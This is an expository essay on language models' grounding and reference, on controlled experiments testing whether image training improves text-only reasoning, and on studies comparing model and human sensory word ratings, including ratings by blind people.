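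Human feedback about truth has its own weakness, which affects both kinds of model. Raters reward what they believe, so if they share a misconception, the model is rewarded for learning it. Perhaps the model's states acquire the function of pleasing raters, and are accurate only when the raters are right. One reply is that raters' beliefs mostly depend on the facts, and that evolution also works through rough proxies. Feedback from running a program avoids the problem because the result doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it is available only for software.

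### Objections to the theory itself

Harnad is unconvinced. In a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. Most words need only indirect grounding, through other words. He and his colleagues found that a learner who knows about 1,000 suitable words can learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. But those 1,000 need direct grounding, which for Harnad is the ability to recognize and handle the things they name. A person can learn about uranium from testimony because they already know what "heavy" and "metal" mean. Blind people, he adds, understand what sighted people tell them through their own experience. A text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from.

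The two sides disagree mainly about firsthand experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a chain of testimony can carry reference to a receiver that has none, while Harnad thinks the receiver needs some. On Harnad's test, images are worth more than Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, because a vision-language model can recognize an apple in a photograph even though it can't pick one up. He would want an autonomous robot, which "would have a shot at it". But requiring the system to handle objects seems too strong, since someone paralyzed from the neck down since birth has never handled an apple and can still know perfectly well what the word means.

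Others reject the theory for reasons that apply equally to vision-language and text-only models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that organisms achieve grounding by dealing with surroundings that matter to them. Language coordinates with that connection but doesn't create it, and a theory of content developed for organisms does not carry over to language models. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that only a speaker's intention settles which meaning an ambiguous word like "bank" has, and that language models lack the necessary kind of intention. If that is right, adding images would not help. *LLMs and meaning (again)* also doubts that theories based on biological function apply to language models, and criticizes Jumbly Grindrod and Holger Lyre, two philosophers who use such theories to defend the view that the models' outputs have meaning.

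Readers of the blog post raised a simpler worry. Wolfgang Stegemann observed that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until it behaves successfully. The theory can answer the thermometer objection because it requires more than correlation. The controller is harder to answer, and the theory's defenders may have to accept that some simple machines represent things. That would be less absurd than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about something. They don't claim that the model understands anything, any more than an edge-detecting neuron understands edges.

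They also admit that the right theory for neural networks may differ from the one for animals, and that a model's states may track features of the world that match no human concept. The state behind the word "dog" would then refer to something, but perhaps not exactly to dogs.

### Reference and ability

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference gets us if it isn't evidence of understanding. It gets us fairly little toward AGI, which is a matter of abilities. An edge-detecting neuron represents edges but can do almost nothing else. The model that found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm produced a result computer scientists had thought impossible, and the result is correct whether or not the model's words refer to anything. Harnad could accept this without changing his mind, since he regards mathematics and computation as manipulating symbols by their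 shapes, which takes no understanding.

Reference matters a great deal to anyone whose definition of AGI requires genuine understanding. But even Harnad's test for grounding is a demanding test of ability. He would be ready to believe that a robot means what it says if it could pass for a person over a lifetime.

The amount of information in the training data affects a model's abilities more directly than reference does. A model can learn only what its training data carries information about, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect their imaginary S-model to converse better than a language model, whatever its words refer to.

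## What training on images does to reasoning in text

If learning from images improves a model's general ability to reason, the model should also do better on questions without pictures. Text-only tests are therefore the most direct way to check whether vision gives a model a better foundation.

Comparing released models doesn't provide that check, because they also differ in size, training text and further training before release, and developers publish little about these differences.

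The exam scores in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 are weak evidence on whether learning from images improved the model's reasoning. With image input, GPT-4 scored 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and a version without image input scored 157. On the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, they scored 60 and 48 out of 150. But on the easier AMC 10, the version with image input scored 30 and the other scored 36, both below the 37.5 that a blank answer sheet would have earned. Both versions scored 298 on the bar exam. Where a multiple-choice question had a picture, OpenAI gave its text-only models a meaningless file name instead, so these scores mostly measure the value of seeing the diagram.

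In 2024 Jiayu Wang and colleagues introduced SpatialEval, a set of questions about subjects such as mazes and maps that a model can receive as text, a picture or both. Vision-language models often did worse with the picture than language models did with the text. When the questions came only as text, though, vision-language models beat the language models they were built on. Visual training may have helped, but the vision-language models had also trained on extra text, such as captions and instructions, which could explain the result.

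### Images against blanks

In the cleanest experiment so far, Wu, Wu and colleagues (*More Than Seeing*, October 2026) trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for any one token). Both models in a pair trained on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text documents, in the same order. One model received the images. For the other, the team replaced every image patch with the same blank placeholder and left the captions and surrounding words in place.

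This removes the flaw in the Kosmos-1 comparison, where the model with images had also trained on more words. The blank model is an unusual text-only model because it trained on millions of captions without their pictures.

The team measured the benefit of images as a relative gap in loss:

Δ = (L_blank − L_image) / L_image

The gap is the percentage by which the blank model's loss exceeds the image model's, so losses of 2.16 and 2.00 give a gap of 8%. On the words in image-text documents, the gap grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as computing power rose 24-fold. This is unsurprising, because a picture helps a model guess the words of its caption. On ordinary text the gap averaged −0.006% and stayed between −0.095% and 0.128%, so training on images made almost no difference to how well the models predicted it.

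They also did about equally well on 15 general tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, logic and programming. At the largest size, the image model averaged 46.3% and the blank model 45.8%.

The results behind that average differ by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the largest image model beat its blank counterpart in 12 of 13 tests during training and finished with 27.7% against 25.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, it finished behind, with 40.8% against 45.0%. The lead on MMLU-Pro could be real, but the smaller pairs don't show it consistently, and at 590 million parameters the blank model was ahead.

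### Spatial problems in words

The clearest gains came on spatial problems stated entirely in words. The 15 tests included following a described route, finding a way through a maze written as text, and working out where objects lie relative to one another.

| Active parameters | With images | With blanks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.4% | 15.1% | 0.3 |
| 128 million | 24.3% | 20.7% | 3.6 |
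| 340 million | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| 590 million | 28.1% | 27.0% | 1.2 |
| 874 million | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 44.3% | 39.9% | 4.4 |

Model size mattered far more than images. The blank models' scores rose from 15.1% to 39.9% with size, without any visual information, and the last increase in size added 10.8 points. Images added only 4.4 points to the largest model's score.

Even 4.4 points may overstate the benefit, because it comes from the end of training, when the gap was near its widest. Averaged over the 13 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the image model's lead was about 1.9 points, and at three of them the blank model was very slightly ahead. The team trained each model only once, and two runs on identical data can end with different scores, so it is unclear how much of a two-point lead is due to chance.

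In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, the model starts with separate blocks on a table and must list every action needed to build a given tower. One illegal action, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, makes the whole answer wrong. The largest image model finished with 27.6% and the blank model with 21.0%. At the previous checkpoint they scored 21.8% and 5.9%, so the blank model's score more than tripled in the last 25 billion tokens of training. The image model led at 12 of the 13 checkpoints, so its advantage is probably real, but the scores are noisy and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

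The two models also failed in different ways. In one problem, which asked for a tower of ten blocks, the image model succeeded on all four attempts, building the tower from the bottom up in 18 legal actions. The blank model failed all four. On its first attempt, it stacked three blocks, the second of which was wrong, and stopped. Over 1,964 answers each, the blank model gave 1,121 legal plans that missed the goal, most of them too short to reach it, while the image model gave 523. The image model's plans were more complete, but it didn't reliably check whether each step was possible, and it broke the rules in 882 answers, against 427 for the blank model.

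Wu and colleagues suggest that images help most when a model has to keep track of an arrangement and update it. The average gains during the largest model's training were 5.2 points for Blocksworld, 3.0 for navigation and 2.9 for locating objects. They were close to zero for geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense. In the physical common sense test, a model chooses which of two ways of doing a household job would work, and the blank models' score rose from 23.7% to 57.5% as the models got larger. People write much more about household jobs than about the layout of rooms, which may explain the difference in gains.

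A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The team read 96 worked solutions to eight problems, from all 12 models. Of the 27 that reached the right answer, only 13 had a consistent explanation, and nine contained a serious mistake.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The best of them solved about half the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic questions that leading models answer almost perfectly. Images helped most at the largest size, so the benefit might grow with scale. It could also disappear once text-only models can solve the same puzzles.

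### What the images cost

In their July paper, Wu and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of image-text data to estimate how much computing training on images takes.

| Image-text tokens per text token | Extra computation to match a text-only model's loss on text |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% |

Adding 0.3 image-text tokens for every text token, with the model and its text unchanged, would take 30% more computation. The estimate is lower because the image-text documents replace some of the ordinary text. If the text-only model needs 100 units of computation, the mixed model needs 116.9, with 89.9 for text and 27.0 for image-text documents. The 27 units of image-text data therefore replaced about 10 units of text. The October result suggests that this benefit came from the words in those documents rather than the pictures, because blanking out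 the pictures left the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

A developer could instead use the extra 17% of computing power to train a larger text-only model. Based on the blank models' last increase in size, that would add about 1.4 points on the spatial tests. Images added an average of 1.9 points during training and 4.4 at the end. This is a rough calculation from single runs, but it suggests that images are a reasonable use of computing power for spatial reasoning. They produced almost no gain in general reasoning in text.

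The July paper also found that models trained with images did better than text-only models on the text-only maze and map questions from SpatialEval, and that their lead widened as the models grew. But the models trained with images had also trained on more words. In the October experiment, where both kinds of model trained on the same number of words, the image model still led at the largest size, by 50.7% to 46.4% on mazes and 33.3% to 31.9% on maps.

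Tong and colleagues, whose models also learn to predict images, likewise found that training on images hardly affects how well a model predicts text. They trained models on combinations of 0 to 100 billion tokens each of text and images. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved predictions on web pages like those in the training data and slightly worsened them on a different set of documents. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the images the models generated, probably because the test prompts are in words.

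In larger runs, with 520 billion text tokens, a model that also trained on video without captions predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model. Adding images with captions from the web made predictions worse. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, which don't read like ordinary writing. Captions written by an AI model were even less like the rest of the training text, and they worsened predictions more. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce the harm by choosing better captions or using more video.

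Tong and colleagues also warn that vision needs more data as models grow. They estimate that the best ratio of image data to text rises 14-fold between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 100 billion, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. A design that sends each token through only a few parts of the network narrows the difference. The estimate applies to models that learn to generate images, so it doesn't directly contradict Wu and colleagues' figure of 17%, but it is a reason not to assume that the figure stays that low in a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

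Some experiments have found a clearer loss in text ability. For *Should VLMs Be Pre-Trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained about 300 models, most of them small. In one series, they trained every model from scratch on 28 billion tokens and varied the share that came from captioned images. The more image data a model got, the worse it did on text tests, and it also did worse on tests with images.

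Keh and colleagues fixed the total at 28 billion tokens, so every added image took the place of text. Each image used 729 of the 1,024 positions in a training sequence, leaving at most 295 for text. Wu and colleagues kept the amount of text constant and found no such decline, which suggests that Keh and colleagues' models declined mainly because they were trained on less text. Keh and colleagues note that this is a small amount of training and that the pattern might change with more.

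Introducing images to a model that had already completed 80% of its text training, or 3.44 trillion tokens, had a different result. A small share of images slightly improved the text scores, and the best balance between text and vision came when images made up 10% to 20% of the remaining data. Larger shares raised the vision scores further but lowered the text scores, and training on nothing but images and captions hurt both. These models also did better on tests with images than models that had finished all their text training before seeing images. At this scale, a model seems to learn best from images once it has learned a good deal of language, the reverse of the order LeCun recommends.

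### Reading pages as pictures

Converting a scientific page to plain text can garble or drop its equations, tables and diagrams. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more from images of the pages than from extracted text. They gave four existing models further training on the same collection of scientific PDFs in two forms. One version of each model trained on about 80 billion tokens of text that software had extracted from the pages. The other trained on images of the pages, which came to only about 20 billion tokens after the researchers removed blank patches. Both versions also trained on the same additional text and had the same fine-tuning afterwards.

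The version with pictures had to predict them. A frozen encoder turned each patch into a vector, and the model worked through the patches in reading order, guessing the vector of the next one. The loss was

L = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the i-th guess belongs to patch j, and n is the number of guesses. A guess scores well if it is closer to the true next patch than to the other patches in the batch.

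The team then tested the models on questions written only in words. These are the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions:

| Model | No further training | Extracted text | Page pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (accepts images) | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (accepts images) | 27.5% | 30.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 3 (text-only) | 75.1% | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (text-only) | 39.7% | 43.9% | 47.1% |

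Training on page images gave higher scores than training on extracted text for all four models on all four tests, by about 1.7 points on average. The tests were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the AIME mathematics contest and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. A three-point gain on GPQA Diamond is only about six questions, but a gain in all 16 comparisons is unlikely to be chance, even though the comparisons share models and training data.

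This is the best evidence that training on images can improve reasoning in words outside spatial puzzles, and it comes from much more capable models than Wu and colleagues'. Qwen 3.5 scored 82% on MMLU-Pro before the extra training, while their largest model scored 28%. But part of the benefit probably comes from information the extraction software lost. Training on the extracted text lowered Qwen 3.5's score on GPQA Diamond, and better software that also described figures might close some of the gap. The two versions also had different training tasks, so the gain could come from predicting patches rather than from the content of the pictures.

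A page of a scientific paper is also mostly writing. On tests with images, the advantage was greatest for items full of figures, equations and tables, and it vanished for those that were mostly text. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether photographs or video would help in the same way. Their results support training on documents as they appear on the page more than they support the idea that a model has to see the physical world.

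### Removing a visual direction

Higher scores don't reveal whether a model uses anything visual when it answers a question in words. A team in Singapore investigated this by changing models' internal vectors while they worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, first averaged a model's vectors for text, μ_text, and its vectors for images, μ_visual. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

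v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

Dividing by the length of the difference makes v one unit long. The team then gave the model a question containing only text and, in chosen layers, replaced each vector h with

h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here h·v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets what fraction of that to remove. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5). Then h·v = 3 + 4 = 7, and with α = 1 the new vector is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). This removes everything along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With α = 0.5 the result is (2.9, 2.2), which keeps half of the part along v.

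The largest contrast came from Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that turns images into tokens and processes them like words. Removing the direction in one early layer lowered its accuracy by 27.6 points on "navigate", a test in which the model must judge whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the change had not simply broken the model. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and neither did directions that removed the same amount of the vectors' content.

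The team tested ten models from six families and found a similar pattern in nine. In the tenth, a larger Chameleon, the direction mattered only after they recalculated it using real images. Some of the nine also fit the pattern imperfectly. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change barely affected navigation but made the model worse at tracking colored objects. In BAGEL, which can also generate images, the change lowered the GSM8K arithmetic score by 53.6 points, a drop that is hard to call a spatial effect. Long tasks that require tracking something other than space also depend partly on the same direction.

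These results show that the models rely on the direction, but not that it makes them reason better. A model trained without images might navigate equally well by another method. To find out whether images made Chameleon better at navigation, researchers would need to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without them, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether text-only models already contain the same structure. They took the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, the text-only model it was built from. Spatial accuracy fell 18.5 points more than accuracy on logic, so the text-only model was already using that direction for spatial problems. For the newer Qwen3-8B the difference was about 34 points, but accuracy also fell by about 5 points on every task. In the corresponding vision-language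 model the difference was 30 points, and accuracy on logic did not fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual training strengthened a structure that was already there and separated it from other abilities. The comparison is less certain for Qwen3-8B, because its developer has not fully disclosed its training data.

For Chameleon, they instead infer that training on images created the structure, because removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design, lowered its navigation score by only 2.0 points. That inference is weak. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, and two networks trained separately can store the same information along different directions, so LLaMA may handle space along a direction they didn't remove. The Qwen comparison is more reliable because the vision-language model inherited its vectors from the text-only one. It supports the view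 that text carries much of the world's structure.

The kind of image training may also matter. BAGEL and Janus-Pro encode images separately for understanding and generation, so Zhang and colleagues could test each side on its own. In Janus-Pro, removing the direction from the generation side lowered navigation scores by 28.7 points and logic scores by 7.3. In BAGEL, removing the direction from the understanding side did not particularly harm spatial tasks. The researchers suspect that a model learning to draw scenes encodes their layout in a simple form it can reuse in text, but they say only controlled training runs could confirm this.

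If they are right, Wu and colleagues' experiment may understate how much models can learn from images, since none of their models had to produce one. Tong and colleagues' models did, but the team measured their language mainly by how well they predicted text, and the Blocksworld results show that a model can improve at planning with no change in that measure. Nobody has yet tested whether a model trained from the start to predict photographs and video reasons better in words than an otherwise identical text-only model.

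## What models know of sights, smells and movements

Solving a maze described in words takes almost no knowledge of how things look, smell or feel, but ordinary concepts include a lot of it. Someone who hears the word "flower" may think of a color, a scent and the feel of a petal. A text-only model learns about flowers only from what people have written. A vision-language model also learns from photographs, which show the color but not the scent. Researchers can compare models with people one sense at a time to find out what words supply, what pictures add and what neither provides.

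### Eighteen ratings for each word

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from two public collections.

For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general scales. The team used seven of these scales: how good or bad the thing is, how exciting, how much in control it makes a person feel, how big, how male or female, how concrete and how easy to imagine. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people judged, from 0 to 5, how strongly they experience a concept through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The senses are sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, which covers internal sensations such as hunger. The body parts are the legs, arms, torso, mouth and the rest of the head.

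The team gave four models much the same instructions, four times each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. On the Lancaster questions, ChatGPT kept answering that it had no body and could not experience anything, so the team asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

### Measuring agreement

The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the exact numbers. Suppose that people and a model rate four words for smell:

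| Word | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pasta | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trumpet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Justice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

With n words, and d as the difference between a word's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Trumpet and justice are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The model's low numbers for flower and pasta don't lower ρ, because it ranks both correctly.

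Comparing words on a single scale can mislead, though. Pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, but people think of pasta as more like noodles, which also look and taste like it. Representational similarity analysis therefore combines scales. Suppose the ratings for smell, taste and sight are (4, 5, 4) for pasta, (3, 5, 4) for noodles and (4, 0, 5) for roses. On smell alone, pasta matches roses. On all three scales, the straight-line distance from pasta to noodles is 1, and from pasta to roses it is √(0 + 25 + 1), or about 5.1. The researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and take the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that the model and the person group the same words together.

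### Agreement falls from feelings to movements

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Xu and colleagues tested, for each model and scale, whether the model matched individual people less closely than those people matched one another. With four models, this gave 28 tests on the seven general scales, 24 on the six senses and 20 on the five body parts.

| Kind of scale | Tests | Model matched people about as well as people matched one another |
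|---|---|---|
| General (Glasgow) | 28 | 16 |
| Senses (Lancaster) | 24 | 4 |
| Movements (Lancaster) | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 passed on all seven general scales, GPT-3.5 on four, Gemini on three and PaLM on two. Only GPT-4 passed in the bottom two rows.

Combining the scales gave a less regular pattern. For the OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for movements. For the Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for both senses and movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may do poorly on movement because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. More text might help in the first case but not in the second.

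### Did the pictures help?

To see whether the image-trained models had gained most where sight matters most, the team then measured how strongly each scale correlates with the sight scale in people's own ratings. The correlation is 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.62 for concreteness. It is only 0.02 for torso movement and 0.01 for taste, so these two are the clearest examples of information that pictures don't convey.

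GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales related to sight. How closely each scale was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in the gains across the 18 scales (R² = 0.70), compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that visual training made the models' concepts more humanlike, and that the benefit spread to related scales such as touch.

The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides vision, and it was better at nearly everything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the analysis a pilot. People also tend to write more about how things look than about how they taste, so a better text-only model could improve most on the visual scales without seeing any images. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this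 as evidence that the sensory weakness persists, but it also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

Their own figures for individual agreement complicate matters further. The table gives the gap between a model and people in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with a person as closely as another person would, and a negative number means it agreed more closely, probably because a model's answers resemble an average of many people's.

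| Scale | Correlation with sight | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1 | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.69 | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Taste | 0.01 | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Torso movement | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

The Google pair fits the expected pattern, since Gemini hardly improved on taste and got worse on the torso. But GPT-4 closed almost the whole gap on taste, and photographs are an unlikely source for that. (These gaps depend on how closely people agree with one another on each scale, so they are not directly comparable with the R² figures.)

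Someone can also rate a sensory experience correctly without having had it. A person who lost their sense of smell long ago would still give "garlic" a high score. The scales are also coarse. They measure how strongly people smell a thing, so "flower" and "gasoline" could both score 4 although nobody would confuse the two smells. Matching human ratings perfectly would show that a model knows which senses people use for which things, which is much less than knowing what a flower smells like.

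### Pairs that differ mainly in vision

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by testing vision-language models against the text-only models they were built from. The test has 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all in words, that people can answer by imagining a situation. Examples include which fruit has the roughest skin and whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

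| Text-only model | Score | Score of the version with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

Vision added 2.3 points on average, though some of that gain may come from the extra text in the visual training. The larger Qwen2 model scored 13 points higher than the smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 30 models in the study, scored 69%, while people scored 86%.

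Nearly all the models did worst on the questions about sight. A small Llama model got 38% of those right and 71% of the questions about the other senses, whereas people did about equally well on both. Many of the visual questions require imagining a change to an object, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after it is turned 45 degrees. The low scores may reflect weak spatial reasoning more than ignorance of how things look.

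Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's vector for a word like "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". Guessing would be right half the time. BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest overall, at 72%, while VisualBERT, a version of BERT also trained on images, scored 64%. CLIP scored highest on visual words, at 75%, and its image training may have helped there, but it did worse than BERT on words for the other senses.

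*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found the same drop from the Glasgow scales to the Lancaster ones. Three models that accept images (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama 3.2 model) did no better on the sight scale than the other models.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Leading models have closed much of the gap on the senses, but not on movement. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models with a different set of human ratings, covering 751 nouns and 14 scales. Five of the scales concern the senses (color, visual form, touch, hearing, and taste and smell together) and one concerns the body's own motion. These are the correlations with people's ratings for some of the models:

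| Model | Accepts images | Senses | Own motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, got most of the way to the leading models' scores on sensory knowledge. The vision-language model of the same size scored far lower, but this doesn't show that images did harm, because the two models may also differ in training data and fine-tuning. Among the text-only Llama models, the sensory score rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion, which suggests that small text-only models know little about the senses partly because they are small.

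The scores for motion show no such trend. Llama's fell slightly with size, and the best came from Gemma 3 12B, one of the smaller models. A single scale is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the movement results from 2023. The ratings have also been online for years, and the risk that models have trained on them grows with time. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which might do better.

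### What models leave out of abstract ideas

Models agree much less with people when nobody tells them which qualities to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people list four things that come to mind for an abstract noun, such as "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" for "sympathy". The researchers classified these, in order, as something people sense, something social, an inner state and a loose association. They compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for 293 nouns.

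The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, while two panels of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. Inner states made up 32.5% of people's answers, 13.5% of both GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's, and 7.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Loose associations made up 45% to 48% of the three models' answers and 26% of people's. Bigger models did no better. Asking the models to recall moments when they had "personally experienced" the word lowered their scores.

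Chlapanis and colleagues think the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. On the 93 nouns in both tests, the models reached 78% of the human level in the rating test and 32% in the listing test. In two Gemma 3 models, they also found internal components whose activity followed people's ratings, sometimes more closely than the models' answers did.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. In a second listing experiment, models did better on concrete words, but the best model still scored 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people.

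It is unclear how much this matters for AGI. A model could list unusual associations for "justice" and still reason well about a court case. The models in this study agreed with one another far more than with people, and that shared pattern may be linked to ability. In the reverse-dictionary study, Ningyu Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one that used the word ratings) compared how dozens of open models organize concepts. Models whose organization was closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. Capable models may be converging on a way of organizing concepts that works well but isn't especially humanlike.

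### Teaching the ratings directly

A model can also learn the missing ratings from numerical examples. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The similarity between the model's and people's arrangements of the new words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before training, its sight ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, even though the model accepts images.

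The improvement went beyond the words in the training set. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses reached 0.58 on English words, and its similarity to people on movements rose from 0.11 to 0.35, although it had seen no ratings of movement. The model probably already had much of the knowledge, and the training taught it to express that knowledge on a scale from 0 to 5. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people rating most words below 1 for taste, which leaves little variation to learn from.

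They also trained a version on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but it was hardly better at rating words, and on 5 of the 11 scales it did no better than the original model. If the training had given the model a richer grasp of the senses, the benefit should have carried over more easily between the tasks. The experiment therefore narrows the gap in ratings without giving the model anything like a sense of taste. It also weakens the original gap as evidence that text-only models lack sensory knowledge.

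### People blind from birth

Blind people are the nearest human comparison to a model trained without images. For *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns on the six senses. They asked how strongly "people" experience each thing, as the researchers who tested ChatGPT did. They chose this wording because they expected blind participants to answer zero for sight if asked about their own experience.

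The blind group's ratings for sight averaged 4.09 and the sighted group's 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. For touch, the blind group's ratings were clearly higher, at 3.35 against 2.74. So people can learn which things others mostly see without ever having seen those things themselves. This is another reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of experience.

Ratings of individual words differed more than the averages. Across the 100 words, blind and sighted participants' ratings correlated at 0.94 for smell and 0.93 for touch, but only 0.55 for sight. Blind participants rated kerosene as much more visual than sighted participants did, and perfume as much less visual, perhaps because they hadn't seen the bottles.

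Color is a harder test, because nobody can touch or hear it. Speed and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that blind people know orange is more like yellow than green. Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models have learned something similar. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites work by Patel and Pavlick (2022) in which text-only models learned to use directions such as left and right.

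Knowing how colors relate to one another is easier than knowing the colors of particular things. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults know about the appearance of animals. The groups broadly agreed on size, height, shape and texture. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, though only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. They disagreed most about color, though it is the feature sighted people find easiest to put into words.

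That is hard to explain if blind people learn appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues argued that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it has a red breast.

Two groups replied the same year. Molly Lewis and colleagues argued that patterns of word use are a source of visual knowledge. Markus Ostarek and colleagues argued that the way sighted people talk is little help in learning the typical colors of animals. Kim and colleagues answered that language does help, but through inference rather than counts of which words occur together. A modern language model may use both word patterns and inference, so its success would not settle which explanation is right for blind people.

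Some tests with people suggest that patterns of word use matter. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that the number of other words with similar patterns of use has a larger effect on how quickly blind people recognize a word than on how quickly sighted people do.

Later studies also found the largest differences for animals. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used fewer silent gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as many for things they could pick up. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differed more in judging the similarity of birds than of places. The blind participants' brains still had areas specialized for living things.

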